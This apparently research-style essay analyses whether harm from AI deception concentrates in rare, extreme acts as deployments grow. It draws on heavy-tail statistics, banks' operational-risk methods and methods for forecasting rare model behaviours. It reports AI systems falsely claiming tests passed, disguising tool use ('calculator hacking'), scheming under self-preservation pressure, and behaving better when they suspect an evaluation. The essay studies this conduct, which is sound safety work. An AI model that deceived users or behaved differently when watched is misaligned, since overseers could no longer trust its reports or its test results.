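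The lognormal has a higher boundary. The theorem guarantees a single big jump only when the excess is well above s × √n × ln n, which for σ = 1 is about $360,000, or nine standard deviations of the total. In practice the switch seems to come at around six standard deviations, but no company will ever see a year that bad. So although the lognormal with σ = 1 is subexponential and the theorem holds for it, the thin-tailed explanation applies to any bad year that could realistically occur.

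At α = 1.5 the variance is infinite, and large excesses are fairly common and usually due to one act. The single big jump is most useful in this range, because the worst act accounts for a small part of the harm in an ordinary year but is the main cause of a bad year.

*Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations* (2009) proves that when the total is unusually large, the terms other than the largest behave like an ordinary sample and become independent of it. Removing the worst act from a year of unusually high harm should therefore leave what looks like an ordinary year. *Probabilities of large values for sums of i.i.d. non-negative random variables* (2021) extends this pattern to α = 1, but notes that it does not occur below 1. The formula for P(H > x) still holds there at extreme values of x, but there is no usual level around which the other acts fluctuate,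 because a few enormous acts make up most of the harm even in an ordinary year.

A single act can also look like a long series of harms. Wang and Samorodnitsky study averages over a moving window and find that when one window is bad, nearby windows are bad too, as long as they contain the same extreme value. *Clustering of large deviations in heavy-tailed moving averages* (2026) finds the same single cause in processes with long memory, where a shock influences later values for much longer. A company that tracks its losses over the past twelve months could therefore see a year of alarming figures, then a sudden return to normal when the act drops out of the window, even if the system's behaviour didn't change at either point.

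### Harm above a threshold

The remaining version of premise 2 concerns expected harm. For a Pareto distribution with α above 1, acts costing more than u account for a share

(x₀/u)^(α − 1)

of it. At α = 1.5, acts above $10,000 make up 10% of the expected harm, and there are about ten of them a year. At α = 1.1, they make up 55%, with about 15 a year. For the lognormal the share is 23% at σ = 2 and 0.1% at σ = 1, and for the exponential it is practically zero.

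At α = 1.1 and a higher threshold of $1 million, acts above the threshold make up 35% of the expected harm, but one occurs only about once in ten years. In the other nine years, the company's worst act typically accounts for a tenth of its losses or less. The claim about typical years therefore fails, even though much of the expected harm comes from these rare acts.

When the mean is infinite, so is the expected harm above any threshold, and only shares of recorded harm are meaningful. In the data that Wheatley and colleagues compiled, breaches of more than 50,000 records were fewer than a tenth of all events but accounted for about 99 percent of the stolen records. Nearly 40 percent of the events had no known size. If those were mostly small, as seems likely, including them would barely change the 99 percent figure.

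### How banks use the single-loss approximation

Banks have applied the single big jump to operational risk, which is the risk of loss from failed processes, people and systems or from outside events. It includes rogue trading, fraud and computer failures. Peters and colleagues cite the £1.3 billion loss that destroyed Barings Bank in 1995 and the €4.9 billion that Société Générale lost in 2008. Under the international rules known as Basel II, large banks could use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against such losses. Regulators have since replaced this option with a standard formula.

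Horbenko, Ruckdeschel and Bae (2011), in *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk*, describe the usual method. A bank divided its losses into eight business lines and seven types of event. For each combination, it separately estimated the number of losses in a year and their size. It then combined the two estimates into a distribution of the yearly total, which is a sum of random severities, like H. The bank had to hold enough capital to cover the 99.9% quantile, the total that only one year in a thousand would exceed.

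No simple formula exists for that quantile with the distributions banks normally use, and simulation is slow because the years that matter are so rare. The *single-loss approximation* avoids the problem by turning the single big jump around. If a total above Q has a chance of E[K] × P(X > Q), then Q is the severity at which

P(X > Q) = 0.001/E[K]

A bank with an average of 100 losses a year needs only the severity that one loss in 100,000 exceeds.

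Peters and colleagues point out that, under this method, the capital depends only on the average number of losses and the far tail of their sizes. The thousands of ordinary losses in a bank's records don't affect it, and neither does year-to-year variation in the number of losses, provided that number is thin-tailed.

When the worst few acts set the total, estimates of it are extremely sensitive to a few observations. Horbenko and colleagues note that if a bank estimates a 99.9% quantile directly from 5,000 losses, five freak values are enough to make the result meaningless. Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood doesn't solve this, because a single observation can still have unlimited influence. The bank also can't be certain whether a huge past loss was a freak or a sign of what is to come.

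### Where the approximation fails

*Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (Shevchenko, 2010) tests the single-loss approximation on yearly totals made up of an average of 100 losses, each drawn from a lognormal distribution with a median of 1. For σ = 2, the approximation converges on the exact answer at high quantiles, while approximations based on a normal curve perform badly. The exact 99.9% quantile is about 5,853, and the single-loss approximation gives about 5,060, which is 14% too low but useful for a one-line calculation.

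For σ = 1, Shevchenko calls the result "very bad". The formula gives about 71 for the once-in-a-thousand-years total, although the average annual total is 165. Both distributions are heavy-tailed and subexponential, so the theorem applies to each. But the theorem holds only in the limit, and at σ = 1 the 99.9% quantile is still far from that limit.

The running example shows the same failure on a larger scale. For a lognormal with σ = 1 and 10,000 acts, the formula gives a 99.9% quantile of $33,000, but the true value is about $3.16 million.

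An obvious correction is to add the expected total of all the other losses. Hernández, Tejero and colleagues (2012) review several corrections of this kind in *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables*. In Shevchenko's example with σ = 2, adding 99 times the mean loss raises the estimate from 5,060 to about 5,790, within about 1% of the exact answer. In the running example with α = 1.5, the correction raises the estimated quantile from $4.6 million to $7.6 million.

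With σ = 1 and 10,000 acts, the corrected formula puts a bad year's excess over the expected total at $33,000 instead of about $156,000, nearly five times too small. The formula assumes that one large act causes the excess, but the excess really comes from thousands of acts being slightly larger than usual. The corrected total of $3.03 million is still close to $3.16 million because nearly all of it is the expected total, which can be calculated without the approximation.

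The correction becomes too large as α approaches 1 from above, because the mean grows without limit. At α = 1.01 and a minimum of $100, the mean is $10,100, and the correction for 10,000 acts adds about $101 million. Most of that comes from acts larger than the single loss of about $850 million that the formula has already counted. Hernández and colleagues replace the mean with the average of losses no larger than that single loss. This average is always finite, and using it here reduces the correction to about $15 million.

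They also find that the formula's errors shrink with heavier tails and higher quantiles and grow with the number of losses. At α = 0.5, where an exact solution is available for comparison, the uncorrected formula is off by about 0.005 percent at the 99% quantile. The formula is thus most accurate when a few losses make up most of the total.

*Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (2016) tests the formula against ten million simulated years of lognormal losses with σ of 1 and 2, and also concludes that the error can be significant at values that matter for bank capital. *Fast, Accurate, Straightforward Extreme Quantiles of Compound Loss Distributions* (Opdyke, 2016) finds that a widely used refinement of the formula contains a discontinuity that can bias the capital figure, whether or not the mean is finite.

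Peters and colleagues found that accuracy for lognormal losses depended heavily on σ. For inverse Gaussian losses, their other example, neither the basic formula nor a refined one came close enough to the simulated values. The inverse Gaussian's tail falls off exponentially, so although they present it as heavy-tailed, it is thin-tailed in the sense used here, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the formulas to work for it.

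### Which version survives

A heavy-tailed distribution is not enough to make premise 2 true in practice, as the lognormals with a small σ show. The premise requires α to fall within a certain range, which depends on the version of the premise.

When α is below 1, the worst act makes up a large part of the total harm in both ordinary and bad years, however many acts there are. Premise 2, as most people would read it, is true only in this range.

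When α is between 1 and 2, the worst act's share of a typical total shrinks as acts accumulate, quickly at 1.5 and very slowly at 1.1. Throughout this range, a very bad year is still likely to be due to a single act. The worst 1% of acts cause at least half of the expected harm only when α is about 1.18 or less, and their share falls to 10% at α = 2.

When α is above 2, only the single big jump still holds, and as α rises it holds only for years further from the average. For a lognormal, the result depends on σ in the same way. The worst 1% cause half of the expected harm once σ reaches about 2.3, while at σ = 1 none of the three versions matters in practice.

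The argument about AI deception concludes that a larger deployment adds harm mainly through rare, extremely harmful acts. Because this is a claim about expected harm, it depends on the threshold version, which for a power law requires an α not far above 1. If α were estimated at 1.5, the least harmful 99% of acts would account for most of the expected harm, although a single act would probably still account for the worst year on record.

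## What a larger deployment adds

If premise 3 holds, the severity of each deceptive act is an independent draw from the same distribution, and a larger deployment only means more draws. (Copies of one model may not fail independently, which is a separate problem.) The worst act, the expected total harm and the average harm in a company's records then change quite differently as the deployment grows.

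### The worst act

The worst of n Pareto losses grows as n^(1/α), so a thousandfold increase in use makes the worst loss about 100 times larger at α = 1.5, 530 times larger at α = 1.1 and 19,000 times larger at α = 0.7. If losses are instead exponential with a mean of $300, the same increase adds only about $2,070 to the worst loss, whatever the deployment's original size.

The lognormal lies between the two. At σ = 2, going from 10,000 acts to 10 million raises the harm from the typical worst act about 18-fold, from $83,000 to about $1.5 million. Another thousandfold increase in the number of acts raises it only about 10-fold.

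If harm follows a power law, a larger deployment increases the harm from the other very harmful deceptions along with the harm from the worst one. According to *Theory of Financial Risk*, the largest value is roughly 2^(1/α) times the second largest, where α is the power law's tail exponent. This ratio is about 1.6 at α = 1.5 and 2.7 at α = 0.7, regardless of the number of deceptions.

### Expected harm only keeps pace with use

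The main objection to the argument about scale is a line of arithmetic. When the mean severity is finite,

expected total harm = interactions × rate × mean severity

In the running example, with one deceptive act in 100,000 interactions and a mean severity of $300, the expected harm is 0.3 cents per interaction, whether the deployment has a thousand interactions or a trillion. The formula doesn't include the shape of the tail. It also doesn't require the acts to be independent, because expected values add up even when the acts are linked.

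A larger deployment doesn't shift expected harm towards the tail either. A thousand times as many interactions bring a thousand times as many of both $100 acts and million-dollar acts. At α = 1.5, acts above $10,000 cause 10% of the expected harm whether the deployment is small or large.

The objection also applies to how use is divided among companies. Under premise 3, a thousand companies with a million interactions each face the same total expected harm together as one company with a billion, and the harm from the worst act has the same distribution. Both depend on the total amount of use in the world, and the size of any one deployment only determines who bears the loss.

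As long as the mean harm per interaction is finite, expected total harm grows in proportion to the number of interactions. A larger deployment doesn't make any single interaction more dangerous, though most of the added harm may still come from rare acts.

### What a pilot misses

One reply concerns what a company can observe. Suppose a system commits 1,000 deceptive acts in a pilot and then 10 million in a full deployment. At the usual rate of one deceptive act per 100,000 interactions, the pilot covers 100 million interactions and the deployment a trillion. If the deployment lasts a year, it handles about 2.7 billion interactions a day, so it matches the pilot's total in less than an hour.

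If the severities follow a Pareto distribution with α = 1.1 and a mean of $300, acts costing more than $1 million cause 35% of the expected harm, but only about one act in 105,000 is that costly. The pilot has a 1% chance of including one, while the deployment will include about 95. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that events nobody observed during development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

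The expected harm per act is $300 in both the pilot and the deployment, but the average comes out at about $165 in a typical pilot and about $240 in a typical deployment. The company would see the average rise by nearly half and might well conclude, wrongly, that the system had got worse or that scale itself was dangerous.

The pilot and the larger deployment each have roughly a 91% chance of falling short of $300, but the shortfall shrinks from $135 to $60 because the deployment captures more of the rare, large losses. In about 15% of cases, harm per interaction seems to fall between the pilot and the deployment because the pilot happened to include an unusually large loss.

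The table gives median results for other distributions. The first four have a mean of $300, and the last has an infinite mean and a minimum of $10.

| Severity distribution | Worst act, pilot | Worst act, deployment | Average act, pilot | Average act, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $2,200 | $4,900 | $300 | $300 |
| Lognormal, σ = 2 | $24,000 | $1.5 million | $290 | $300 |
| Pareto, α = 1.5 | $13,000 | $5.9 million | $290 | $300 |
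| Pareto, α = 1.1 | $20,000 | $88 million | $165 | $240 |
| Pareto, α = 0.7 | $330,000 | $170 billion | $840 | $44,000 |

The reply is weaker than it sounds, because at α = 1.5 the average rises by only about 4%, which no company would notice. The effect is large only when α is close to 1 or below it. At α = 1.05, the pilot would typically show about $100 per act and the deployment about $170. A pilot is much more misleading about the worst act, which at α = 1.5 grows from $13,000 in the pilot to nearly $6 million in the deployment.

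The pilot does contain a warning, though, because at α = 1.1 its worst act typically costs about $20,000, some 120 times the average, which an exponential distribution would almost never produce. Taleb points out that one enormous value can rule out a thin tail, but a run of small values can't rule out a heavy one. His example is Argentina's stock market, whose record looked much less extreme before the crash of 12 August 2019 than after it. A company would miss the warning if it looked only at its pilot's average, but might catch it by fitting a distribution to the largest losses.

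### When the mean is infinite

The objection fails if α is 1 or less, because harm then has no finite mean to multiply by. At α = 0.7, a thousandfold increase in use multiplies the typical total by about 19,000, so harm per interaction rises about 19-fold.

*An unexpected stochastic dominance* (Chen, Embrechts and Wang, 2022) showed that the average of several independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean is more likely than a single such loss to exceed any given amount above the minimum. *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended this to averages over different numbers of losses. With α at 1 or below, the average over 10 million acts is more likely than the average over 1,000 acts to exceed any amount above the minimum, such as $1,000 or $1 million.

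These results also cover losses that occur only after a triggering event. This fits deception, since most interactions contain no deceptive act and cause no harm of this kind. Each interaction must have the same chance of triggering a loss, and the triggers must be independent of the sizes of the losses, but the triggers can depend on one another in any way. The average harm per interaction, counting the harmless ones, is then at least as likely to exceed any given amount in a larger deployment as in a smaller one.

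Chen and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the mean is finite, because averages over 1,000 and 10 million acts then have the same expected value. If one average were larger at every level of probability, its expected value would be larger too.

An infinite mean alone does not guarantee that the average of more draws is at least as likely to reach any given amount. The St. Petersburg lottery pays $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8 and so on, and has an infinite mean. One ticket pays at least $8 with probability 25%, but the average of three tickets reaches $8 with probability about 24%. Chen and colleagues could prove this property for the lottery only when the larger number of tickets is the smaller number multiplied by a power of two.

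Real losses have a ceiling, so harm per act must eventually stop growing as deployments get larger. With α = 0.7 and a minimum of $10 again, but no loss above $1 billion, the pilot would still show an average of about $840 per act, because it has almost no chance of reaching the ceiling. The deployment would average about $8,300 instead of $44,000, and a deployment a hundred times larger would average about the same. But harm per act would still be about ten times higher in the deployment than in the pilot, so a company that scaled up the pilot's average, as the objection does, would budget for only about a tenth of its losses.

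### Forecasting the riskiest query

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for using a small test to predict what behaviours will appear in a much larger deployment. The method forecasts how likely a behaviour is but does not estimate how much harm it would cause.

An ordinary test runs each query once and records whether the model misbehaved. If none of 1,000 queries triggers the behaviour, the results don't show how likely each one was to trigger it. Jones and colleagues instead measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. They either sample many responses to the same query or calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model.

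They forecast three things for a deployment of n queries:

- the *worst-query risk*, which is the highest elicitation probability among them
- the *behaviour frequency*, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, such as 0.5
- the *aggregate risk*, which is the chance that at least one response shows the behaviour if the model answers each query once

The overall risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If each of 90,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a bad response, the chance of at least one is 59%.

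The forecasting technique is called the *Gumbel-tail method*, after a distribution that the maximum of a large sample often approaches. It has five steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). This spreads out very small probabilities. For example, 0.001 becomes −1.93 and 0.5 becomes 0.37.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and estimate the share S of queries that score higher than each. For the highest of 1,000 scores, this is about one in 1,000.
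3. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to those ten points.
4. Extend the line to find the score that one query in n exceeds, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert that score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose a line fitted to a test of 1,000 queries estimates that one query in 100 scores above −2.0 and one in 1,000 scores above −1.5. These scores correspond to elicitation probabilities of 0.06% and 1.1%. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.5 to the score, so one query in 100,000 would score above −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 19%. The riskiest query in the test triggered the behaviour about once in 90 attempts, but the line predicts that the riskiest of 100,000 queries would trigger it about once in five.

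Jones and colleagues give two reasons to expect a straight line. The first is a theorem from extreme value theory, which implies a straight line if the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, as they do for many distributions. The second is an analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the error falls in a regular way as training continues. Searching more queries for the riskiest one is a little like training for longer. Neither reason guarantees a straight line for a given model and behaviour, so the method has to be tested.

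### How accurate the forecasts were

Most of the tests concerned requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances, used 100 to 1,000 of them as the evaluation set, and forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested two Claude models and the corresponding base models.

Their comparison was with a *lognormal baseline*, which fits a normal curve to all the scores and so draws mostly on ordinary queries. (This is a lognormal distribution of −ln p and has nothing to do with lognormal severities.)

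| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel-tail | Average error, lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk, dangerous information | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, dangerous information | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, dangerous information | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Worst-query risk, misaligned choices | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Behaviour frequency, misaligned choices | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so 1.7 means the forecast was off by a factor of about 50. A minority of very bad forecasts raised the average, but 72 percent of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the baseline. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a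 model look safer than it is.

The last two rows of the table are closer to deception. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was a misaligned action, such as seeking power or resisting a shutdown. The worst-query errors are small partly because the probabilities were much higher to begin with. When they averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well. They caution that answers to synthetic multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does when it can respond freely.

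None of these behaviours is a deceptive act. The method would work the same way for deceptive acts, such as falsely reporting that tests had passed, if someone could reliably recognise them in a response.

The stated limits are substantial. Ten scores determine the whole forecast, so it depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the evaluation set. That set may not reach the part of the tail where the line is straight. The tests covered deployments up to a thousand times the size of the evaluation set, but real ones can be millions of times its size. The method also assumes that deployment brings more queries of the same kinds as the evaluation set, though users find new uses for a model and attackers adapt to it.

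### Later tests

That last assumption caused trouble when Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real prompts in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). They used toxic messages from a public collection of chats and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, it was off by a factor of about 60, although the deployment set was only eight times the size of the evaluation set.

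They trace such errors to several causes. Random noise in the top scores tends to make the forecast too high. The forecast is too low when the tail is heavier than the straight line implies, or when deployment includes a rare kind of prompt that the evaluation set lacks. Jones and colleagues used an automated generator that wrote the queries for each substance from a single template, which makes rare kinds of prompt less likely. This may explain why they found mostly overestimates.

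A missing kind of prompt also matters to the objection about expected harm. Mean severity stays the same if a deployment grows by attracting the same sort of users, but it may rise if the deployment expands into hospitals and banks. Each interaction would then be more dangerous on average, but the cause would be the change in what people use the system for, since a small deployment in a bank would be just as dangerous per interaction.

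Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model so that its behavior fits the forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version cut the squared error on the toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2. The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters.

Other researchers have focused on measuring small probabilities with less computation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) contrasts its precise estimates for individual rare events with the approach of Jones and colleagues, which is better suited to predicting when failures will emerge at scale. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) combines the two ideas. Using 30 percent of a set of 7,725 queries, it reliably estimated how likely the riskiest of the unseen queries was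 to exceed various thresholds. However, this is a short extrapolation, because there were only a little over twice as many unseen queries as sampled ones.

Forecasts of ordinary misbehaviour rates have become fairly good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes making forecasts by replaying past conversations with a new model in place of the old one and counting how often the new model misbehaves. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including lying about tools, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

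*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved a deception called "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this to the user as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the true rate was 35.2. The paper attributes most of its largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. Each case of calculator hacking presumably does almost no harm, so even a 21-fold error in the rate would hardly affect the total.

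The most costly deceptions are too rare to find by replaying conversations. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at behaviours that occur about once in 200,000 messages. In the pilot example with α = 1.1, a million-dollar deception occurs about once in 10 billion interactions, about 50,000 times less often.

### From probability to severity

A forecast of worst-query risk can't replace a forecast of the worst loss, because an elicitation probability can't exceed 1, but a loss can be a million times the average. The query most likely to trigger a deception may also cause little harm. For example, a query with a 90% chance of producing a lie that costs $1 has an expected harm of 90 cents, while one with a 0.1% chance of producing a lie that costs $1 million has an expected harm of $1,000.

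In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring severity. They grade each response by its length or repetition, both of which waste computing power and therefore money. To reach the extremes, they run a batch of prompts, keep those with the most severe responses, generate variations that are at least as severe, and repeat. They then multiply the fractions kept in each round by the fraction of the final batch that reaches the target severity. If three rounds each keep the worst tenth and a fifth of the final batch reaches the target, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. Some estimates took as few as 200 evaluations. But they build their prompts from random combinations of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and they warn that the probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour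 occurs in deployment.

A severity version for deception would first need a dollar figure for each act, counting only the harm that a truthful answer would have prevented. It would also need a figure for near misses, just as elicitation probabilities cover behaviours that didn't occur. When a reviewer catches a false report, the recorded harm is zero, so the figure should instead be what the report would have cost if nobody had checked it. That cost depends on what the system had access to and who was relying on it, neither of which appears in the text of a response.

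The extrapolation would need only a small change. Schwarzer and Niekum note that the straight line fails for scores with a Pareto tail. But if severities are Pareto, plotting them on a logarithmic scale too makes the line straight, so it could be extended in the same way. If severities are lognormal, this forecast would be too high.

Estimating α precisely would be harder, because ten losses give it a standard error of about a third of its value. If α is really 1.5, the worst act in the deployment of 10 million should be about 460 times as harmful as the worst in the pilot of 1,000. An estimate of α one standard error too high would put that multiple at about 100, and an estimate one standard error too low would put it at about 8,000. Using the 100 largest losses would narrow the range to between about 270 and 920, but only if the worst tenth of the pilot's acts already follow the same power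 law as the far tail.

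## Deceptions that are chosen, and copies that act alike

Premise 3 treats every deceptive act as an independent draw from one fixed distribution of severities. There are two reasons to doubt this. First, a system that deceives for a purpose may do so mainly when a lot is at stake, so how severe an act is would affect whether it happens at all. Second, all copies of a model share the same weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), so a single flaw can produce thousands of deceptive acts at once.

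### When the stakes affect the decision

Many recorded deceptions seem to occur regardless of the stakes. A coding agent that falsely reports passing tests gets its task accepted, whether the code runs a hobby website or a bank's payments. We call these deceptions *habitual*. A deception is *chosen* if its likelihood depends on how much it would achieve and on the risk of detection, whether or not the AI consciously deliberates.

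Suppose a deception advances the system's aim by g if it succeeds and sets it back by c if somebody detects it, which happens with probability d. Deceiving then pays on average when

(1 − d) × g > d × c

g has to exceed only about a hundredth of c if the chance of detection is 1%, but nine times c if the chance is 90%.

A system that followed this rule would commit unusually harmful deceptions only if its own gains rose with other people's losses and checks were no stricter where the stakes are high. But people usually check more carefully when the stakes are high, as they do with large payments, so the rule might favour small deceptions that nobody checks. That would make the tail of the harm distribution thinner.

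If selection does favour high stakes, it makes the tail of a power law heavier. Suppose the harm that a deception could do follows a Pareto distribution across tasks, with a tail index of 2.5. If a system deceives equally often in every task, the severities of its deceptions have the same index. If its chance of deceiving is instead proportional to the stakes, the index falls to 1.5, and the share of harm from the worst 1% of deceptions rises from 6% to 22%. More generally, if the chance of deceiving is proportional to the stakes raised to the power k, the index changes from α to α − k. A negative k, meaning more honesty at higher stakes, raises the index.

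The effect has a limit, because a probability can't exceed 1. Once the stakes are high enough that the system deceives every time, the index returns to 2.5. If the stakes are thin-tailed to begin with, this kind of selection leaves the severities thin-tailed too.

### Adding rare, chosen deceptions to frequent ones

One deployment could produce both habitual and chosen deceptions. If a share ε of all deceptive acts are chosen, the expected harm per act is

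(1 − ε) × m₁ + ε × m₂

where m₁ is the mean severity of habitual deceptions and m₂ that of chosen ones.

The running example has 10,000 acts a year, and we assume that the habitual ones cost $300 on average. We also assume that one act in a million is chosen and that these acts cost $1 billion on average. (Both figures are invented.) The chosen deceptions then add $1,000 to the expected harm per act, which is 77% of the total. The table shows what happens as chosen deceptions become more or less common.

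| Share of acts that are chosen | Expected harm they add per act | Their share of expected harm | Average wait for one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $10,000 | 97% | 10 years |
| 1 in 1 million | $1,000 | 77% | 100 years |
| 1 in 3.3 million | $300 | 50% | 330 years |
| 1 in 10 million | $100 | 25% | 1,000 years |
| 1 in 100 million | $10 | 3% | 10,000 years |

Chosen deceptions account for most of the expected harm when ε exceeds roughly m₁/m₂, or about one act in 3.3 million. If they cost $10 million on average, that threshold would be about one act in 33,000. Nobody has measured ε or m₂, so the example shows only that a tiny ε is not enough reason to dismiss chosen deceptions.

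A small, separate group of very harmful acts can concentrate harm as a power law does, even without a heavy tail. If both kinds of deception in this example have exponential severities, the far tail of the mixture is exponential too, and premise 1 is false by the strict definition. But when one act in a million is chosen, the worst 1% of acts still cause about 78% of the expected harm, more than under the Pareto with α = 1.1.

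### What the frequent kind can't reveal

If one act in a million were a chosen deception, the company would see none of them in 99 years out of 100. In each of those years it would record losses of about $3 million, though its expected annual loss was $13 million. If better training halved the habitual deceptions, the measured rate of deception and the recorded losses would also halve, but the expected loss would fall by only 12%.

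Observed rates of deception mostly measure the habitual kind. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them, which is ample data for estimating how common such reports are. If a kind of deception appeared in none of the sessions, the same data could only show, with 95% confidence, that it occurs in fewer than about one session in 2,900. In general, when an event never occurs in n observations, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n.

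By this rule, a company would have to observe about ten million deceptive acts, none of them chosen, to be confident that chosen ones account for less than half of its expected harm. At 10,000 acts a year, that would take a thousand years. Somebody would also have to recognise a chosen deception when it occurred, and the most successful ones leave no record.

The two kinds may share a cause, such as a general tendency towards dishonesty. If so, a rise in small lies would be a reason to expect more large ones. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found nothing catastrophic among their 698 incidents, but they regard lying to users and ignoring direct instructions as precursors to more serious scheming. Even if they are right, a rise in small lies wouldn't show whether chosen deceptions make up one act in a thousand or one in a billion.

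Tests can miss chosen deceptions entirely. *Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that pursues its hidden aims only when it is sure that it is in real use, and otherwise behaves as though it were being evaluated. Such a system would have a perfect test record regardless of ε.

### Whether behaviour varies with the stakes

The evidence on stakes is mixed. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compared the stakes of a situation with how deceptively the model Llama-3.3-70B behaved. In two sets of tests, deception clearly increased with the stakes. In a third, the model became more likely to disclose a possible rule violation to an auditor as the violation grew. In a fourth, high stakes were associated much more strongly with pressure on the model than with the dishonesty that the pressure produced. The paper calls the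 relationship "still very unclear", and the results don't settle whether k is positive or negative.

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) uses 400 scenarios in which an agent has a harmless short task. The scenarios can also include a long-term goal such as self-preservation, hints about pursuing that goal, pressure such as the threat of replacement, and different kinds of monitoring. An explicit long-term goal increased scheming the most in all five agents tested. Pressure often led agents to reason about scheming without acting on it. Monitoring had mixed effects, which don't fit a simple rule that more risk of detection means less deception. In several models, scheming increased when the agent knew that only its actions were being observed.

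Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed, so their rates don't show how often models scheme in ordinary use. Selection for severity also depends on the possible harm to other people, but the pressure in their scenarios came from what the agent itself stood to lose, which may be quite different.

Some evidence suggests that models choose to deceive when they are more likely to succeed. In *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025), language models played a game in which one could mislead another. Three of the four models deceived the other model in most trials when it trusted them fully and they could see the conversation so far. In other settings, some models deceived in no more than half of the trials but succeeded at least 95 percent of the time when they did. These models may have chosen the trials where deception was likely to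 work, though an easily fooled opponent would produce the same success rate.

### Whether behaviour varies with suspicion of a test

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. The largest recent change comes from a small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026). Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 took an illegitimate shortcut in 34 percent of attempts in a test environment. With one added line stating that the environment measured agents' behaviour, the rate fell to 7 percent. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days and covers one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

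*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a similar effect for hidden bias, where a model's own values influence an answer that it presents as neutral. Telling a model explicitly that the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all the models tested.

Models also seem to be growing more aware of testing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, which linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three other recent models. But Anthropic did not report whether that awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

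Results from OpenAI point the other way. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in similar real work. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's true objective or a false one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. The models were apparently misreading the test, which is hard to reconcile with a strategy of behaving well only under observation.

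None of these experiments measured harm, and a model that behaves better in tests does not necessarily prefer high stakes outside them. But the mixture is very sensitive to errors of the size that peralice found. If a company estimated from tests that one deceptive act in 5 million was chosen, it would attribute 40% of the expected harm to chosen deceptions. If chosen deceptions were actually five times as common as the tests suggested, their share of the expected harm would be 77%.

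### Failures without a purpose

The opposing view is that capable models mostly fail by being erratic. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving a model the same task many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average response, and variance is the scatter of its responses around that average. A model that gives the same wrong answer 30 times out of 30 has only bias. If its answers jump between options, much of the error is variance. *Error-incoherence* is variance divided by total error, and it runs from 0 for perfectly consistent errors to 1 for errors with no consistent direction.

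They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and questions about safety-related behaviour, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder tasks take longer, they also compared attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were about as accurate but still more incoherent. Longer reasoning may make more of the wrong answers look plausible, which would depend more on the question than on the model.

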